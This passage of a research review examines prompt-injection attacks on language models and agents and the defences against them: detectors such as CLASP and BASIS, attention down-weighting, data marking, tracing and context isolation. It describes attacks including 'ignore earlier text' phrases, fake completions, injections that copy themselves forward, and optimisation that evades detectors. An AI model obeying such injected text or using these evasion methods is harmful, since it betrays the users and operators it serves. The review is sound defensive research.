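| Instruction to ignore earlier text | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| Fake completion | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All three combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |

The combined attack raised the success rate by 25 percentage points on Jamba and by 11 on the smaller Llama model, but lowered it by 11 on the larger Llama model. Le Mercier and colleagues take this as a sign that overwriting phrases strengthen prompt injection against hybrid models.

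The results for the fake completion alone, however, suggest that it doesn't work by overwriting a recurrent state. It multiplied the success rate by 1.455 on Jamba and by 1.463 on Llama-3.3-70B, a pure transformer. Jamba's success rate rose by more percentage points (22 against 13), but it started higher. An attack that relied on overwriting a recurrent state shouldn't produce nearly the same proportional gain on a model without one.

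The larger Llama model became harder to attack only when the added text included an instruction to ignore the earlier text. Its training may have made it less likely to follow that familiar instruction. If so, the gap between Jamba and Llama on the combined attack could reflect differences in training rather than architecture.

None of these tests examined Jamba's recurrent state. A further test could restore that state to its value before the phrase, leave the attention layers' cache unchanged, and let the model continue. If the injection then succeeded less often, the overwritten state would be part of the cause. The swapped-cache experiments on altered photographs isolated the effect of cached keys and values in a similar way.

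### CLASP, a detector for overwriting phrases

The same researchers, Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), later built a detector, described in *CLASP*. By then they rated overwriting phrases alone as a negligible threat to hybrid models, but a high one when an attacker combines them with an injected instruction. CLASP scans a document before the main model reads it. It uses the outputs of Mamba's blocks, unlike detectors that read a transformer's attention weights, so it can protect any model, including one it has no access to.

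Mamba-2.8B processes the document, and for every token the software extracts 409 measurements, such as the average and spread of a block's output, from 26 of the model's 64 blocks. A classifier built from decision trees then estimates how likely each token is to belong to an overwriting phrase, using the 200 most informative measurements in the main results. The software flags the document if any token scores above the threshold.

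In the test scenario, an employer uses a language model to screen job applicants. Le Mercier and colleagues took 2,483 résumés and made three versions of each: one unchanged, one with one or two of 15 overwriting phrases inserted, and one with harmless sentences of similar form in the same places. The harmless versions keep the classifier from learning to treat any inserted sentence as an attack.

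The table shows the F1 score for whole documents. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged documents that contain an attack) and recall (the share of attacked documents that the detector flags).

| Phrases missing from the training data | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| One at a time, average of 15 tests | 96.9% |
| All five direct commands to forget or ignore | 94.3% |
| All five imitations of system or error messages | 98.3% |
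| All five special tokens and claims of deleted or blocked memory | 82.2% |

The last three rows average 91.6%, the figure Le Mercier and colleagues give for structurally new phrases. CLASP did worse than this average on special tokens and claims of deleted memory, where it missed 17% of attacked résumés. The 96.9% also comes from an easier test than it seems, because the test documents in that row still included the 14 phrases the classifier had trained on.

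All five figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on the same documents they used for scoring. Anyone deploying the detector would have to set the threshold before seeing a new kind of attack, and the best token-level threshold shifted considerably for new phrases.

False alarms would matter more in real use, where attacks would be rarer than in the test set, a third of which contained one. On the hardest group of phrases, the reported precision and recall imply that CLASP flagged about 9% of clean résumés. If only one résumé in 100 contained such an attack, about 11 of every 12 flagged résumés would be clean. For phrases from its training data, the false-alarm rate was about 0.4%, so at the same attack rate roughly 7 in 10 flagged résumés would contain an attack.

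The tokens most likely to cause false alarms included semicolons, dashes and the pronoun "I", so people with certain writing styles might be wrongly flagged more often. Le Mercier and colleagues recommend that a person review each flagged résumé before the employer rejects anyone.

They also argue that CLASP should work on other kinds of document without retraining because it detects corruption of the state itself, but they tested it only on résumés. The attack phrases include the plain instruction and the fake spam alert, neither of which significantly harmed Mamba in the revised results. If CLASP flags these as reliably as the effective phrases, it may be recognising how attacks are usually worded. That would still be useful against familiar wording, but it would offer less protection against an unusual phrase that does overwrite the state.

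The researchers didn't test CLASP against an attacker who knows how it works and adapts the overwriting phrase to avoid detection. CLASP also isn't designed to catch an injected instruction that comes without such a phrase, so the researchers suggest running it alongside an ordinary prompt-injection detector.

CLASP processes about 1,030 tokens per second on one GPU and 32 CPU cores. At that rate, an average résumé takes just over a second, and a 100,000-token document takes more than a minute and a half. The delay is a particular drawback for recurrent and hybrid models, since speed on long inputs is one of the main reasons to use them.

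## Detecting and reducing attention to injected text

CLASP reads the outputs of Mamba's blocks because a recurrent layer has no attention weights to inspect. In a transformer, these weights measure how much attention a token gives to the user's request and how much to outside text. Several detectors use them to recognise an injection before the model replies. A defender can also reduce the attention given to injected text, or mark untrusted text so that the model handles it differently.

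### How Attention Tracker works

*Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko et al., 2024) introduced the approach. It examined attention from the last token of the prompt, which most directly affects the start of the reply. On ordinary prompts to Llama-3-8B, certain heads directed much of this attention to the developer's instruction. When the data contained an injected instruction, the attention in those heads shifted to it. The types of attack that succeeded most often also drew the most attention away from the developer's instruction.

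Most heads don't show this shift clearly, so the method first has to find the ones that do. The researchers had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made an attacked copy of each by adding a simple injected instruction. For every head, they added up the attention weights on the tokens of the original instruction, $I$:

$$A = \sum_{i \in I} a_i$$

They then compared the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of $A$ over the normal sentences ($N$) with those over the attacked ones ($M$). The method keeps a head only if

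$$(\mu_N - 4\sigma_N) - (\mu_M + 4\sigma_M) > 0$$

Suppose a head gives the instruction an average of 0.60 of its attention for normal sentences and 0.10 for attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The left side is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so the method keeps the head. If the average for attacked sentences were 0.25, the left side would be −0.05 and the method would reject the head, even though its attention to the instruction had fallen by more than half.

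To test a new prompt, the detector averages $A$ over the heads it kept and flags the prompt if this average, called the focus score, is below a threshold. In Llama-3-8B, the rule kept 0.3% of the heads, or about three. On a public set of single prompts from the company deepset, averaging over these heads gave an AUC of 0.986, compared with 0.821 for averaging over all heads.

Across five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 on the deepset prompts and 0.99 to 1.00 on a second benchmark. Two classifiers that use only the text scored 0.69 to 0.97 on the same data.

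The operator needs access to the attention weights, which usually only the developer has for a closed model. In hybrid models, only the attention layers have these weights, so a detector could miss an injection that acts mainly through the recurrent layers.

### Long tool results

Hung and colleagues' tests used short, single prompts. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tried the method on agents, where the injection sits inside a tool result. They also built a trained alternative, AttnDA, which uses every head and weights each by how well it separates normal prompts from attacked ones. Apart from a small stabilising term, the weight of a head is

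$$w = \frac{\mu_M - \mu_N}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_N^2}$$

Here the means and variances describe the head's attention to the instruction as a share of its total attention to the instruction and data. AttnDA takes a weighted sum of the heads' shares. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the same five models, after training on the artificial sentences and after training on examples from the benchmark.

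| Benchmark | Attention Tracker, artificial | AttnDA, artificial | Attention Tracker, same benchmark | AttnDA, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset, single prompts | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject, emails | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent, tool results | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo, banking and Slack | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker worked as reported on the deepset prompts but was close to chance on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's prompts are much longer, and the focus scores of its normal and attacked prompts largely overlapped. Kawasaki and Lee attribute the poor result to long, structured tool results, but their tests don't separate the effects of length and structure.

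In Qwen2-1.5B, attention to the instruction rose under attack in about 42% of heads on AgentDojo. Attention Tracker discards all of these heads because it keeps only those where attention falls.

AttnDA scored 0.94 on AgentDojo, a promising but uncertain result because the experiment used only 51 samples in total. The confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00 and doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on one of the other three benchmarks instead, it scored 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need labelled attacks from the kind of agent they want to protect.

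Reading the weights can also take a lot of memory. Hung and colleagues call the overhead negligible because the model computes attention anyway, but efficient software avoids storing the full table of weights. Kawasaki and Lee found that storing it raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. The table grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a prompt ten times as long would need about a hundred times the extra memory. Software that kept only the last token's weights would avoid most of this increase, but Kawasaki and Lee haven't built it.

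### Whether the model will follow the injection

An injection can be present without affecting the reply. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five signals from inside a model, scoring them separately on successful and failed attacks. The study used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The table gives each signal's AUC for distinguishing each group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

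| Signal | Qwen, succeeded | Qwen, failed | Gemma, succeeded | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention shift (Attention Tracker) | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure to an injection in a tool result | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Resemblance of the untrusted text to a system message | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Attack-related concepts the model could express | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
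| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Attention Tracker was the best detector of successful attacks on both models but a poor detector of failed ones. PIShield, a classifier trained to recognise injected prompts, showed the reverse pattern. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model can easily recognise and reject an obvious injection, while an injection works only if the model attends to it when preparing its reply.

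Differences between the attacks could explain part of this. The researchers replaced some failed attacks with reworded versions that succeeded, all of which ended with a similar added directive. These make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might partly be reacting to the directive. But they make up only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, where the gap for Attention Tracker is just as large, so the rewording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

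Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, built a defence on the same distinction. A detector that rejects every injected prompt also blocks the legitimate task in it, even when the model would have ignored the injection. BASIS therefore makes two predictions from the last token's attention. For each head, it computes

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the head's total attention to the instruction and to the data. One classifier uses these ratios to estimate the probability that an injection is present, and another estimates the probability that the model will follow it. BASIS rejects the prompt only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds.

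Without any defence, Qwen3-8B ignored 322 of 500 injections when given a plain sentiment-classification prompt. Attention Tracker rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 40 of them and missed 8 successful attacks. Across six models and four tasks, BASIS caught 93% of successful attacks and needlessly rejected 18% of failed ones. Translation was the hardest task, where it needlessly rejected 31% of failed attacks.

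Distinguishing whether an injection is present from whether it succeeds matters more than having two classifiers. The probability that an injection is present was a weak predictor of success (AUC 0.71), but a single classifier trained to predict success did almost as well as the pair (AUC 0.949 against 0.953).

*Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (2025) also focuses on whether the model will follow injected instructions, but it uses the model's written reasoning instead of attention. Its defence, IntentGuard, identifies the instructions that a reasoning model intends to follow and checks whether any came from untrusted text. The paper reports strong resistance to adaptive attacks and a negligible loss of usefulness on Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B.

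Dormant attacks are a particular problem for BASIS, which predicts whether the model will follow an injection in its next reply. If a prompt passes the check, the injected span stays in the context. A span designed to take effect after a trigger question might attract little attention until that question arrives, so a check when the document first enters the context could correctly predict no immediate harm. The operator would have to repeat the check on every turn. The attention studies test injections in a single prompt or at the step where the agent receives them, so detection accuracy is unknown for a span that has been dormant for several turns.

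### Attacks optimised against a defence

*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) examines how stronger attacks change attention. It tests two defences that fine-tune a model to ignore instructions in the data. StruQ separates the data with reserved delimiters and trains the model on examples with injections. SecAlign also trains the model to prefer answering the user's request over answering the injected one.

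Both defences looked much stronger against an ordinary automated attack than against Checkpoint-GCG, which the researchers developed using saved versions of the model from the defence's own training. The table gives attack success on 50 prompts, with the same total computation for both attacks.

| Model | StruQ, ordinary attack | StruQ, Checkpoint-GCG | SecAlign, ordinary attack | SecAlign, Checkpoint-GCG |
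|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50% | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 90% | 100% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 52% | 90% | 32% | 84% |

Outside attackers don't normally have the saved versions, so these figures measure weakness under a deliberately strong test. But some of the resulting attack texts also worked on a separately released model with an improved version of SecAlign, and an attacker can approximate the saved versions from the original and defended weights.

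The researchers then gave the fully defended Llama model the text from each stage of the attack and measured attention in heads chosen by Attention Tracker's method. Text from the earliest stages barely changed the model's attention. Text from the middle stages quickly moved it from the user's request to the injection, and later text kept it there. The attack had optimised only for the attacker's chosen reply, so the shift in attention was a by-product.

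This is good news for a detector that the attacker doesn't know about, because a better attack may also be easier to see. An attacker who knows about the detector can include it in the optimisation. Qin and colleagues tried this against BASIS on Qwen3-8B, using one task and one prompt template:

| Attack | Would succeed with no defence | Successful attacks that BASIS missed | Success with BASIS |
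|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix, 500 samples | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Optimised to evade the prediction of success, 50 samples | 90% | 27% | 24% |

The rise from 0.6% to 24% occurred because many more attacks would have succeeded without a defence and because BASIS missed a larger share of them. In three other tests with optimised attacks, BASIS caught every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Each test used only 50 samples, so the true attack success rate could be as high as about 6%.

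### Lowering a span's attention scores

Detection leaves the operator with a choice between rejecting a prompt and accepting it. A defence that lowers attention could let the model continue while reducing the effect of the injected text. The software subtracts an amount $b$ from the scores of the span's tokens before the softmax:

$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i - b}}{\sum_{j \in \text{span}} e^{s_j - b} + \sum_{j \notin \text{span}} e^{s_j}} \qquad \text{for } i \text{ in the span}$$

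In the earlier example of a 50-token span in a 10,000-token context, the span scored 6 above the other tokens and received 67% of the attention. Subtracting 4 reduces the lead to 2 and the span's share to 3.6%. An attacker who can raise the span's scores by another 4 points gets the original share back:

| Amount subtracted | Span's share, score lead of 6 | Span's share, score lead of 10 |
|---|---|---|
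| 0 | 67% | 99% |
| 2 | 22% | 94% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 67% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 22% |

Masking the span completely, which is the same as subtracting an infinite amount, removes this option for the attacker but also prevents the model from using the text. An assistant can't summarise a web page it isn't allowed to attend to. A smaller subtraction causes a milder form of the same problem. If the 50 tokens held the answer to the user's question instead of an attack, subtracting 4 would still cut their share of attention from 67% to 3.6%.

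The defender could avoid this drawback by reducing attention to only the injected sentences, but would first have to find them. Reducing attention to all outside text requires less precision, but the software still needs a record of where each passage came from. It usually has one when a tool result first arrives. After compaction, however, a summary may attribute a web page's words to the user, and the defence would then treat them as trusted. The detectors Attention Tracker and BASIS also depend on a clear boundary between the instruction and the data, since both compare attention to the two. Gupta and Tembey made that boundary explicit in every test prompt and acknowledge that it may be less clear in real agents.

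Lowering attention to the span just before the reply affects only the direct route from the span to the answer. The experiments with hidden photographs showed that the relayed route can be enough to influence the answer. To limit that route too, the software would have to start lowering the span's scores as soon as the span enters the context, and do so for every later token.

### Attention and cause

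A high attention weight on a span of text doesn't prove that the span caused the reply. *Important You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of models that grade students' work, found that an instruction injected into an answer received more of Qwen3-4B's attention than the marking criteria. Every warning the researchers added to the prompt reduced attention to the injection, but the warnings that received more attention weren't consistently better at stopping the attack.

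The classifiers in BASIS suggest that the relationship also varies between heads. BASIS typically used 100 to 300 heads to predict attack success on Qwen3-8B. In roughly half of them, more attention to the original instruction counted toward a prediction of success. Qin and colleagues suggest that these heads respond to the conflict between the two instructions without resolving it. If so, lowering attention to the injection in every head might have little effect in some of them.

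*IterInject* (2026), a paper on attacks against agents, describes a causal test that blocks or weakens attention from the last token to the injected span in selected layers, then checks whether the agent still makes the harmful tool call. The opposite test increases attention to injections that had failed and checks whether they start to work. Both tests change only the last token's attention, so an attack that still succeeds when this attention is blocked may have been relayed through intermediate tokens.

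MELON, a 2025 defence that Kawasaki and Lee describe, checks whether the user's request caused an action, without measuring attention. It reruns each step with the request masked. If the agent still makes the same tool call, something other than the request probably prompted it, and MELON flags the call. This requires running the model twice at every step.

### Marking untrusted text

Marking doesn't hide text from the model or require the defender to find the injected sentence. It tells the model which text is data and relies on the model to treat it accordingly. The simplest marks are delimiters in the prompt. Qin and colleagues compared prompt templates using a robustness score, which is 1 minus the average probability of success that BASIS predicts for a set of attacks. The scores closely tracked the actual success rates. These are averages over four tasks:

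| Prompt template | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Separate roles for instruction and data | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Delimiters | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Strongest template, with the task repeated and a safety rule | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

Delimiters helped the two larger models only modestly and the smallest not at all. Repeating the task and adding an explicit safety rule helped much more. Qwen3-32B went from the least robust of the three to the most robust, perhaps because it follows instructions well, including the attacker's when the prompt is plain and the developer's when it is strict. These attacks weren't optimised against the templates. StruQ and SecAlign combine delimiters with training, but Checkpoint-GCG, an optimised attack, still overcame both.

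An attacker can imitate a delimiter because it is made of tokens, like the rest of the context. *ASIDE* (2025) instead marks data in the embeddings, where the attacker can't write. An embedding is the list of numbers that a transformer converts each token into before its first layer. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by 90 degrees, which turns a pair of numbers $(x, y)$ into $(-y, x)$. The same word therefore has different embeddings in an instruction and in a document, and the model can distinguish them from the first layer on.

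ASIDE reduced the success of direct and indirect injections on several Llama, Qwen and Mistral models without safety training or loss of usefulness. The reported tests cover only single-turn prompts. In a longer conversation, the software would need a rule for marking the model's own replies, which may repeat claims from a web page. StruQ and SecAlign also resisted ordinary attacks, so the harder test for ASIDE is an attack optimised against a model that uses the rotation.

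*CounterSteer* (2026) changes the representations of untrusted text further inside the model. Its working hypothesis is that a particular direction in these representations distinguishes injections the model follows from those it resists. It estimates this direction from the difference between the two groups' average representations, then shifts the representation of every token in a tool result away from it. The aim is to keep the information in the text while removing what makes the model treat it as an instruction.

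CounterSteer applies the change to all tool content, so it doesn't have to locate the injection. This also alters harmless results, and the paper treats some loss of usefulness as acceptable. Because CounterSteer edits the untrusted tokens themselves, later tokens that attend to them in higher layers receive the edited version, so the change should weaken the relayed route as well as the direct one, provided the software applies it when the text first enters the context.

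An evidence filter acts before the model reads anything. Phan and colleagues report that theirs was the only defence in their comparison that remained usable against a fully adaptive attacker, although some planted passages still got through.

### Tracing an answer to its source

When a defence fails, an operator may want to know which passage caused the harmful reply. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches for that passage by removing parts of the context and measuring how the probability of the reply changes. This gives more direct evidence of influence than attention weights do.

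The simplest version removes one passage at a time. If $O$ is the reply, $T$ the full set of passages and $p$ the model's probability of giving that reply, the score of passage $T_i$ is

$$p(O \mid T) - p(O \mid T \text{ without } T_i)$$

Removing passages one at a time doesn't identify the source of a reply when two passages can each produce it alone. Suppose an attacker plants the same false claim twice. The false answer has a probability of 0.95 with both copies, 0.94 with only one and 0.05 with neither. Removing one copy lowers the probability by only 0.01, so neither appears to have caused the answer.

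Shapley values, a method from game theory, solve this by adding the passages in different orders and averaging each passage's effect. In the example, a copy adds 0.89 when it comes first and 0.01 when it comes second, so each copy scores 0.45. TracLLM averages only the largest effects, such as the top 20%, because most orders give little information about a passage's influence.

Calculating such scores for every passage in a long context takes many runs of the model. TracLLM reduces the work by scoring groups of passages. To find the 5 most influential of 200 passages, it can start with 10 groups of 20, keep the 5 groups with the highest scores, split each in half and repeat. After about six rounds, each remaining group contains a single passage, and TracLLM has scored about 60 groups instead of 200 passages, although each score still takes several runs.

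In one test, TracLLM found 89% of the false passages that the PoisonedRAG attack had planted among a question-answering system's documents. Wang and colleagues also tried asking the model to cite its own sources, but an injected instruction could make it cite the wrong passages. A later method, *AttnTrace* (2025), goes back to using attention weights to find planted passages.

Tracing can identify only text that is still in the context. If compaction has already copied a false claim from a web page into a summary, TracLLM may correctly identify the summary, but the operator would need the earlier history to find the page.

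## Short and isolated contexts for sensitive work

An operator who can't reliably detect injected text can still limit where it goes and how long it stays. Software can cut old text from the history, restart the session with an empty context, or isolate a subtask in a context of its own and pass back only the result. It can also limit what enters a context at all, for example by accepting email only from known senders. These measures stop different forms of persistence:

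| Measure | What it stops | What can still cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting old text | The original text, once it leaves the window | The first reading, and copies in later replies or summaries |
| Restarting the session | The whole conversation, including the model's replies | The first reading, and saved memory or notes carried over |
| Isolating a subtask | The raw text reaching the main agent | An attack on the subtask itself, and harmful content in its result |
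| Limiting what may enter | Every form of persistence, for the excluded text | Anything the limit lets through |

Cutting and restarting are fully effective only if the software also discards the keys and values it computed from the removed text. The hidden photographs kept their influence because the software retained the keys and values computed from them.

### An agent that reads 100 documents

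Suppose an agent reads one document at each of 100 steps and makes a decision after each one. With full history, the first decision can be affected by one document, the second by two, and the last by all 100. The number of pairings of a document with a decision it can affect is

$$1 + 2 + \dots + 100 = \frac{100 \times 101}{2} = 5{,}050$$

If the context holds only the five most recent documents, the first four decisions have 1, 2, 3 and 4 documents available and the other 96 have five each:

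$$1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 96 \times 5 = 490$$

The short window removes about 90% of the pairings, but the agent still reads every document once. Only a limit on what enters reduces the number of first exposures:

| Arrangement | First exposures | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 100 | 5,050 |
| Restart after every 10 documents | 100 | 550 |
| Window of five documents | 100 | 490 |
| Window of one document | 100 | 100 |
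| Full history, only every fifth document admitted | 20 | 970 |

Isolation doesn't fit neatly into this table. If a separate worker reads each document, the main agent has no pairings with the raw text, but it keeps the 100 results, which gives 5,050 pairings of a result with a decision.

How much a short window helps depends on when an injection takes effect. Suppose the first document contains an injection that the agent has a 30% chance of obeying on first reading, and an independent 1% chance of obeying at each later decision while the text remains in context. The attack then succeeds in 74% of runs with full history and 33% with the five-document window. If the agent could obey only on first reading, both figures would be 30%.

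Jia and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning are closer to that last case, because the first reading determined most outcomes. A short window should be more effective against a dormant attack, provided the trigger question comes after the text has left the window.

An injection can also stay in the context by making the agent copy it forward. In the *Zombie Agents* experiments, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash, ordinary injections dropped out of the sliding window. Another injection made the agent repeatedly copy the injected text into its recent history, and the text was still in the context at every one of more than 20 later rounds. Each copy counts as new text, so a recent copy remains when the window removes only the oldest material.

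### Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat

Microsoft restarted sessions on a large scale in February 2023, though not to defend against injection. It had just opened a preview of AI-powered Bing, a search engine with a chatbot. In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. It gave two likely causes: long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

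*Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (Prakash, 2023), published in Fortune, reported on 17 February that Microsoft was considering limits on chat length. Microsoft then announced a cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, with a turn defined as one user question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and the context had to be cleared, in Microsoft's words, "so the model won't get confused".

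Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Many users still asked for longer chats, and *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* announced the first increase in the limit. Microsoft also added a turn counter so that users could tell when a reset was coming. Its release notes record the next increase, and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) covers the last two.

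| Stage | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| Initial cap, February 2023 | 5 | 50 |
| First increase | 6 | 60 |
| Early March 2023 | 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March 2023 | 20 | 200 |
| June 2023 | 30 | 300 |

The session limit had risen sixfold within four months. The two posts leading up to the cap give usage figures but not how often long sessions went wrong, so they don't show how much the cap helped.

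As a side effect, the five-turn cap would have limited how long an injected web page could influence a conversation. A page read in the second turn could affect at most four replies. The daily limit did not shorten this further, because Bing cleared the context between sessions. The cap would not have prevented an attack that needed only one reply, and indirect injection did work on Bing's chat when Greshake and colleagues tried it. A user who opened the same page in the next session would have exposed the model to it again.

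### How AgentSys isolates tool output

Restarting a session discards useful text along with harmful text. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective design, in which the main agent keeps its history but never receives raw tool output.

Suppose a user asks the agent to email some colleagues. The main agent calls a contacts tool and specifies the fields it needs, such as names and email addresses. A worker agent with its own context receives the tool's output, the list of requested fields and a compact record of earlier tool calls, but not the user's request or the conversation. It extracts the fields and returns them as structured data, and the software then discards the worker's context. Because the main agent chooses the fields before the tool runs, text in the output can't add to them.

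A worker can call more tools, and each call gets another isolated worker. Before a worker takes an action with side effects, such as sending a message, a separate model called the validator checks the proposed action against the user's initial request and the record of calls. The validator never receives raw tool output, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. If the validator rejects the action, another model removes instruction-like text from the tool's output and the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

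The software checks only that returned data parses as JSON, a standard format for structured data, which is a looser check than the paper's term "schema-validated" suggests. It relies on the worker, which has read the attacker's text, to return only the requested fields. Checking field names and types in software would partly fix this, but a text field could still carry an instruction.

### What isolation contributes

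Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys mainly on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini. They also removed parts of the system to find out what each one contributed:

| Version | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.5% | 30.7% |
| Validator and sanitiser, no isolation | 62.5% | 8.6% |
| Isolation only | 56.1% | 2.2% |
| Isolation and validator | 57.7% | 1.5% |
| Isolation, with all tool output sanitised | 50.9% | 0.2% |
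| Full AgentSys | 64.4% | 0.8% |

Isolation alone prevents most attacks but lowers ordinary performance by about seven points. The full system recovers that loss. It isn't obvious why the extra checks should help so much when there is no attack to stop, and with only 97 user tasks, some of the difference may be chance. The full system's lead over the undefended agent amounts to about one task. On a second benchmark, ASB, attacks on AgentSys succeeded 4.25% of the time.

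When Wen and colleagues tested two stricter forms of isolation on the same tasks, both stopped every attack but left the agent much less useful. CaMeL sends untrusted content to a model that can't use tools and passes only structured, policy-checked results to the model that plans. With CaMeL, the agent completed only 30% of its tasks. With IsolateGPT, which keeps each application in its own sandbox, it completed 6%. The AgentSys team ran both competing systems themselves, using a small model, so the systems might do better in other set-ups.

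Wen and colleagues argue that isolation works by ending repeated exposure to injected text. In undefended runs with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the injection first appeared in the first result, 15% in the second, 6% in the third and never in the fourth. This pattern could arise because the agent rereads early injections more often or because it has more calls left in which to carry them out. The ablations don't separate these explanations, because isolation keeps the main agent from reading the text at all.

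The paper also reports success rates for the undefended agent of 44.5% on tasks with up to three tool calls and 19.1% on longer ones. These are shares of all tasks and add up to roughly the overall 63.5%, so the difference between them partly reflects how many tasks are in each group. Comparing systems within a group avoids this problem. AgentSys scored 39.8% on the shorter tasks, about five points below the undefended agent, and 24.6% on the longer ones, about five points above it. That fits the idea that a cleaner main context matters more as a task goes on.

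### Attacks on the returned data

An attacker who knows the design would target the data that workers return. Wen and colleagues wrote an injection that told the worker to add an extra field, which raised the overall attack success rate from 0.8% to 1.4%. An automated search for better wording raised it to 2.1%. These rates are averages over four groups of tasks. The automated attack succeeded in 6.9% of banking cases but in less than 1% of cases in each of the other groups.

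False data, such as the wrong account number in Fei and colleagues' test, may be harder to stop than instructions. An AgentSys worker could copy such a number into the account-number field. The validator wouldn't check the payment, because it covers only workers' actions, not the main agent's own calls.

Other researchers also need to confirm the results. Security vendor Promptfoo's catalogue entry on this weakness, *Persistent Agent Context Injection*, lists no independent reproduction. Wen and colleagues tested six models, but the newest was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI has since replaced.

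### Documented practice in sensitive settings

There is little evidence that operators of sensitive systems deliberately use shorter context windows. Advice published in 2025 and 2026 focuses on what an agent may access and do, rather than on how much text it keeps.

The clearest link between a fresh context and security comes from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Meta advises that within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

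- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate externally

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three without starting a new session, meaning one with "a fresh context window", should work only under supervision, such as human approval. The rule therefore treats a restart as a security boundary, which holds only if nothing untrusted crosses it. If the agent summarises web pages in one session and reads its summary in the next, the second session has also processed untrustworthy input.

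Meta's rule also allows an agent to change its permissions within a session. The agent might browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. Any text injected during browsing is still in the context. It can no longer make the agent send data out, but it can distort the agent's answer, and Meta says the rule doesn't cover misinformation in a reply.

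The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a similar approach in its *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The practices it lists include:

- sandboxes and limits on network access
- permissions for a single task, and a "logged out" mode in which the agent has no access to the user's credentials
- classifiers that flag attacks
- human confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions

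The Forum warns that people may click through such confirmations without reading them.

Government agencies give similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, for government, critical infrastructure and industry. According to TechInformed, it advises organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy. The French and German cybersecurity agencies recommend limited access rights and human supervision of critical decisions in *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026). This general advice doesn't show how hospitals or banks actually configure their systems.

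In security operations, limiting what enters the context is especially difficult because analysts need to examine material that attackers have written. An assistant that analyses logs, for example, has to read usernames and web requests that an attacker may have chosen. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested injections of this kind on GPT-4o-mini with 200 logs per condition. It compared three defences: structured prompts, sanitised log fields and restricted outputs. All three control the form of the text, not the length of the context.

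### Lost evidence and forgotten restrictions

A shorter context can leave out information the agent needs. An analyst's assistant with a five-document window could miss a connection between a login in the first log and a file transfer in the fiftieth. The evidence filter that Ghaffari and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Isolation causes a related problem when the answer depends on comparing sources, because each worker receives only its own part. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists this difficulty and added system complexity as the main drawbacks of context isolation.

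AgentSys also requires the main agent to name the fields it wants before it knows what the tool will return. This works for an email address but is harder in an open-ended investigation, where nobody may have thought to request the important fact. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow request can exclude useful information and a broad one gives the attacker more opportunity.

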